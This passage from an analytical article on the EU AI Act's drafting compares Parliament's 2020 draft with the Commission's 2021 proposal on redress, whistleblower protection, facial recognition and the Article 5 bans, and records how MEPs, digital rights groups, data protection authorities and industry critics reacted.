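Article 19 would have extended the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the AI regulation. The directive would then have protected an engineer at the Lisbon company from dismissal for reporting that the company had skipped its bias checks. Voss tried to delete the article, according to Parltrack, but the committee kept it. Under the Commission's proposal, the engineer would have had to show that the report also concerned a law the directive already covered, such as the GDPR.

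The fundamental rights assessment was for public bodies that planned to use high-risk AI to support decisions that significantly affected citizens. A welfare office, for instance, would have to consider how a fraud-detection system might affect claimants before using it. Parliament also stressed the importance of such assessments in paragraph 68 of the resolution, but did not require them in any article. The Commission's proposal mentioned only the narrower assessment that the GDPR already required for risky uses of personal data.

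BEUC criticised the proposal for giving consumers no right to contest an algorithmic decision or obtain human oversight, and no remedy if something went wrong. It wanted an effective complaints procedure and collective redress, which lets an organisation sue on behalf of many people. Its director general, Monique Goyens, argued that when a company uses AI to set the price of someone's insurance, the customer should at least be able to know how it reached the decision and to contest it. Parliament had called for much the same in paragraphs 18 and 35 of its resolution, including an impartial human review of claims and money for consumer organisations that help people bring them. Those paragraphs went further than Parliament's own draft law, which gave people a right to seek redress but no express right to have a person reconsider a decision.

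In its memorandum, the European Commission argued that transparent, traceable systems and strong controls after sale would make effective redress possible. Existing authorities would keep their powers to enforce fundamental rights, and separate initiatives would deal with liability for AI. There was a reasonable case for this division, since courts already had rules on discrimination, data protection and defective products, and a second set could have conflicted with them. But the proposal gave authorities access to the technical file, which an injured person would also have needed in order to sue. An injured person's chance of redress therefore depended largely on the promised liability rules.

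In the law they adopted in 2024, Parliament and the Council added a right to complain to a market surveillance authority and, for decisions based on many high-risk systems, a right to an explanation. They also protected whistleblowers and required public bodies and some private ones to assess the effects of certain systems on fundamental rights. In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI liability directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

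## Facial recognition, and how García del Blanco and others judged the proposal

Neither draft law would have banned facial recognition in public places altogether. The European Parliament would have reserved it for public authorities and attached conditions. The Commission proposed to ban live identification by the police, with three exceptions, and to allow most other uses under its high-risk rules.

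### What Parliament would have allowed

Article 12 of the requested regulation would allow only public authorities to use biometric data to identify people at a distance in public areas, and only for a "substantial public interest". They would have to tell the public, keep the use proportionate, and limit it to specific objectives, a specific location and a restricted time. In Recital 38, the European Parliament named the security of individuals and national emergencies as valid purposes and excluded the security of property. It also wanted courts to be able to review the criteria.

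The police could therefore have used cameras at a station to look for a kidnapper, but not for bicycle thieves. A supermarket could not have used facial recognition to spot known shoplifters.

However, Article 12 might not have applied to the supermarket. It is in Chapter II, which applies only to high-risk technologies, and neither list in the annex mentions biometric identification or shops. A court could answer that Article 12, unlike the articles on oversight, bias and the environment, does not mention high-risk systems, and that a rule reserving the technology for public authorities makes little sense if private companies can ignore it.

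### What the Commission would have banned

Article 5 of the 2021 proposal prohibits "real-time" remote biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Short delays count as real time, so the police could not avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before they ran a search. The exceptions cover:

- the search for specific victims of crime, including missing children;
- the prevention of a terrorist attack or of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety;
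- the search for suspects in offences on the European Arrest Warrant list, if the maximum sentence in the country concerned is at least three years.

A court or an independent administrative authority would have to approve each use in advance, although in urgent cases the police could start first and seek approval afterwards. Police could use an exception only if their member state had passed a law allowing it, so a country that passed no such law would have a complete ban.

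The European Arrest Warrant list has 32 categories of offence, including murder and terrorism but also fraud and trafficking in stolen vehicles. The Commission's proposal would therefore have let the police scan crowds for some property offenders if the approving authority found the search necessary and proportionate. Parliament had ruled out such searches in its recital.

Kilian Gross, a Commission official, explained the ban to national governments' experts in September 2021. According to Gross (2021), in *AI Act proposal*, it covered only the use of these systems, so companies could still make and sell them. It did not apply to national security, to searches of old recordings or to private users. The two drafts would have treated common situations as follows:

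| Situation | Requested regulation | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Police scan a square live for a murder suspect | Allowed, with public disclosure and limits of place and time | Allowed as an exception, with a national law and approval |
| Police scan the square live for shoplifters | Contrary to Recital 38 | Banned |
| Police search last week's recordings | Same conditions as live use | Allowed under the high-risk rules |
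| Football club scans faces at its gates | Not allowed, if Article 12 applies to private users | Allowed under the high-risk rules and data protection law |

The last two rows come from real cases Gross cited as examples. After the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, the police used facial recognition to search recordings for rioters. The city's data protection commissioner ordered them to delete the face database in 2018, but a court overturned the order in 2019. In Denmark, the football club Brøndby IF has scanned faces outside its stadium since July 2019 to identify people it has banned. To win approval from the Danish data protection authority, the club accepted several safeguards, such as keeping the system off the internet.

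The Commission was therefore stricter than Parliament on live police searches and looser on almost everything else. It also dropped Parliament's proposed requirement to disclose the use of facial recognition to the public. Such disclosure could undermine a search, since a murder suspect who reads that the police are scanning faces at a station will avoid it. A permanent sign saying that the police sometimes use the technology there might have been enough to inform the public.

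Parliament's only legal basis was Article 114, the internal-market power. The Commission added Article 16, on data protection, for the restrictions on police use. *FR in EC Draft Regulation* (2021), a collection of the proposal's passages on facial recognition, includes the Commission's explanation that these rules protect individuals whose personal data the police process. Denmark has an opt-out from EU measures on policing, and Ireland has a partial one, so the ban might not have bound their police forces.

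### Manipulation and social scoring

The other three bans in Article 5 have no exceptions. Two concern manipulation, one by AI that uses subliminal techniques and the other by AI that exploits the age or disability of a vulnerable group. Both apply only if the AI is intended to distort people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. Gross's examples were a video game whose hidden design reacts to each player and keeps them playing until they lose sleep, and a care robot that coerces old people into following a daily routine.

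The ban would require physical or psychological harm, so it would not cover a system that caused only financial loss, for example by persuading pensioners to hand over their savings. Consumer law might still apply. Parliament had counted financial loss as "injury or harm" in Article 4 of its draft, but it had not proposed a ban.

The last ban would stop public authorities from rating people's trustworthiness over time and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they had done. Gross's examples included a tax office that uses private information on social networks to help choose whom to inspect for fraud. Companies could still score people unless they did so on behalf of a public authority. The Commission concentrated on public authorities because they have more power and people often cannot avoid dealing with them.

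The Commission had proposed none of these bans in the White Paper, and Parliament's draft law had no list of prohibitions, so they probably came from elsewhere. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who became one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the Act, offered an explanation in a May 2021 article for FEPS (2021), a think tank close to Europe's Socialist parties. In March, 116 members of Parliament from several groups had written to von der Leyen asking her to put fundamental rights first. She replied that the Commission might need to "go further" than strict obligations where an application was clearly incompatible with those rights. Benifei saw the bans as confirming this commitment.

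Benifei's account fits the dates better than one based on the October resolution, though he had an interest in crediting Parliament and campaigners were pressing for bans at the same time. He also wrote that the final proposal limited police use more tightly than a version leaked a week earlier, which suggests the Commission was still responding to criticism in April.

### García del Blanco's statement

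Discussing the proposal the day before it came out, García del Blanco told a broadcaster that AI must always have a "human-centered perspective" and should not follow the path of countries like China, which had developed technology for the mass surveillance of their citizens (Euronews, *Artificial intelligence must always be designed to benefit humans, says MEP*, 2021).

On 21 April his group, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), published its reaction in a press release titled *No Big Brother in Europe!* García del Blanco contributed four paragraphs about what European rules should contain. He did not say how well the Commission's proposal met his demands, and he mentioned neither facial recognition nor his own 2020 report. The proposal met his demands only in part.

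García del Blanco wanted the rules to govern "any AI, which may affect EU citizens". The Commission's proposal would have applied to many foreign companies but placed no new requirements on most AI systems, so it did not meet his demand in substance.

García del Blanco also wanted ethical rules to apply over a system's whole life cycle, starting with design, and to provide for human oversight, safety and transparency. This is where the Commission's proposal came closest to his position, with rules on oversight, risk management and monitoring after sale, although these applied only to high-risk systems.

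García del Blanco said that there must be no discrimination or bias in algorithms "at any stage of their development process". The Commission's data checks dealt with part of this. High-risk systems that continue to learn after sale can also use their own biased results as input for later decisions. For example, a system that sends more police patrols to one district will record more offences there, and may then recommend even more patrols. Article 15 would require providers to address this problem, but the proposal did not guarantee an unbiased result.

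García del Blanco wanted the social partners, meaning trade unions and employers' organisations, to play a "crucial role" in the development, deployment and use of AI, but the Commission largely ignored this demand. Under the proposal, an employer could introduce software to monitor staff without consulting a union, unless national labour law required consultation. The European Artificial Intelligence Board could invite outside experts and talk to interested groups, but none of them would have a seat on it. Parliament's own draft was also weak on this point. Under its recitals, national authorities should bring businesses, social partners and civil society together, but unions would have no say over a particular system.

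García del Blanco called for conformity assessment and EU certification before AI was "authorised", and for a ban on applications that were in any way incompatible with fundamental rights. The Commission proposed conformity assessment but not public certification, and most high-risk systems would not need an authority's permission. It proposed banning only four practices. The closest provision to his general ban was Article 67, which would let an authority order changes to a system, or have it taken off the market, if it complied with the law but still endangered fundamental rights. Authorities could use this power only after a system was on sale, and one case at a time.

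### The rest of the Socialist group

The press release described the proposal as "a good start", and García del Blanco's colleagues were more direct than he was about its merits and gaps. Tiemo Wölken, the group's legal affairs spokesman, recalled the proposals Parliament had made in October 2020 under Socialist leadership. After a first look, he was pleased that the Commission "shares most of our views on the ethics". He also wanted the rules to reflect that AI affects citizens and society as well as consumers, including when public authorities use it.

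Ismail Ertug, a vice-president of the group, complained that the proposal lacked bans on harmful military uses and on biometric facial recognition. He wanted to stop the use of facial recognition until it fully complied with fundamental rights, a stricter position than García del Blanco's 2020 draft. Christel Schaldemose, the group's consumer protection spokeswoman, called the proposal "a good starting point" but wanted stronger protection for consumers and a ban on harmful and discriminatory practices.

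In his article for FEPS, Benifei called the proposal "an excellent base" and praised its rules on data quality, cybersecurity and human oversight. But he feared that some governments would interpret the police exceptions broadly. He also objected that companies could assess their own software for monitoring workers, including tools that judge an employee's mood during phone calls. He warned that overburdened authorities might discover violations only after the damage was done.

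### García del Blanco's later positions

García del Blanco does not appear to have published a detailed comparison of the proposal with his report. His clearest disagreement with the Commission, in December 2021, was over supervision. Parliament's special committee was discussing a general report on AI by Axel Voss, who preferred a European AI Board to "a costly new EU Agency". The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) records two amendments in which García del Blanco and several other Socialists asked for an agency instead.

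They argued that an agency would be the most suitable and cost-effective way to supervise complex laws. It would coordinate national authorities, review incident reports every year, issue technical guidance and help small companies. One of the amendments repeats much of Recital 55 of the requested regulation almost word for word, including the task of "developing and issuing" a certificate. But the certificate would now show compliance with "legal obligations", and no longer with the "ethical principles" in the 2020 version.

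These amendments were to a non-binding report, not to the AI Act itself. They show that García del Blanco still wanted the agency he had given up during the 2020 negotiations and did not consider the Commission's Board an adequate substitute. Benifei and other Socialists proposed a vaguer amendment that referred only to a "body".

García del Blanco later represented the Legal Affairs Committee in the negotiations on the Act. According to estrelladura.eu, the website of his Socialist colleague Estrella Durá, the committee had exclusive responsibility for the articles on transparency, human oversight, disclosure to the public and voluntary codes of conduct. This gave him direct influence over the final law, which he had not had over the 2021 proposal.

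García del Blanco told Gavin Allen that regulation always lags behind reality and that the AI Act "was never intended to fix all the problems". The interview, *Don’t turn AI into a Frankenstein monster, says this EU lawmaker*, appeared in the magazine of the Chinese technology company Huawei.

### Calls for a wider ban

On the eve of the announcement, forty members of Parliament called for a ban on facial recognition and other biometrics in public spaces, according to Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate who sat with the Greens, argued that the proposal would spread the technology across the EU and dismissed the conditions on police use as a smokescreen.

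Campaigners raised similar concerns. Drozdiak reports in *Facial recognition, other 'risky' AI set for constraints in European Union* that EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned that the public-security exceptions would become loopholes. Access Now, another digital rights group, considered the bans too limited. Article 19, which defends freedom of expression, had already called for a ban on emotion recognition in January 2021. The Commission instead proposed that people must be told when a system was trying to recognise their emotions, and that some uses by police and border authorities must meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

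The EU's data protection authorities made the most detailed case in a joint opinion in June 2021. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted a general ban on the automated recognition of people in public spaces. The ban would cover faces, voices, fingerprints and the way people walk, regardless of who used the system or why. They also wanted to ban systems that use biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation, and nearly all emotion recognition.

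The authorities objected in particular to the distinction between live and later identification. The Commission had argued that live identification creates a constant feeling of surveillance and has an immediate effect, with little opportunity to check or correct a match. The authorities replied that later searches can be just as intrusive, for example after a political protest. People have much the same reason to stay away from a protest if the police can identify them the next day.

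Gross defended the exceptions with examples in which few people would want the police to do without the technology, such as a search for a kidnapped child, or credible information about an attack on a football match or a murderer on the train from Madrid to Barcelona. He said the prohibitions in general were "deliberately narrow" to keep them proportionate and avoid hindering innovation.

The data protection authorities pointed out that a camera has to scan everyone to find one suspect. They also argued that there would almost always be enough suspects to justify continuous use. Requiring approval for each search partly answers these objections, since a judge can refuse a request that is too broad. How well this worked would depend on how strict judges were. The cameras and databases would also have to be in place before the first emergency.

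Parliament moved towards a stricter position. In October 2021 it voted 377 to 248 for a moratorium on police facial recognition, except to identify victims of crime. In 2023, two of its committees voted to add bans on biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing to the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. In the law adopted in 2024, Parliament and the Council kept the ban on live police identification, with its exceptions, required authorisation for many later searches, and added bans on practices such as most emotion recognition at work and in schools.

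### Objections that the proposal went too far

Some critics thought the Commission had already proposed too much. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, warned in April 2021 that the rules would cripple Europe's young AI industry. In July he estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent.

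Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, disputed these figures. They said the estimated compliance costs applied only to high-risk systems, and that many companies already did some of the required work. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk. The €31 billion estimate is therefore weak evidence that the proposal was too expensive, although a small company whose only product was high-risk could still have faced a heavy burden.

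Voss and other Christian Democrats also worried about relying on traditional regulation. In a December 2021 amendment to his draft report, they wrote that the EU should learn from the GDPR, which they said had low compliance. They argued that checks by courts and regulators after the event would "only scratch the surface", and wanted more use of technical standards, certification, partnerships with companies and regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test new systems under an authority's supervision. The Commission's proposal already included standards and sandboxes. Voss's group also wanted business, research and civil society organisations to attend the Board without a vote, while liberals including Stéphane Séjourné wanted private-sector representatives as members.
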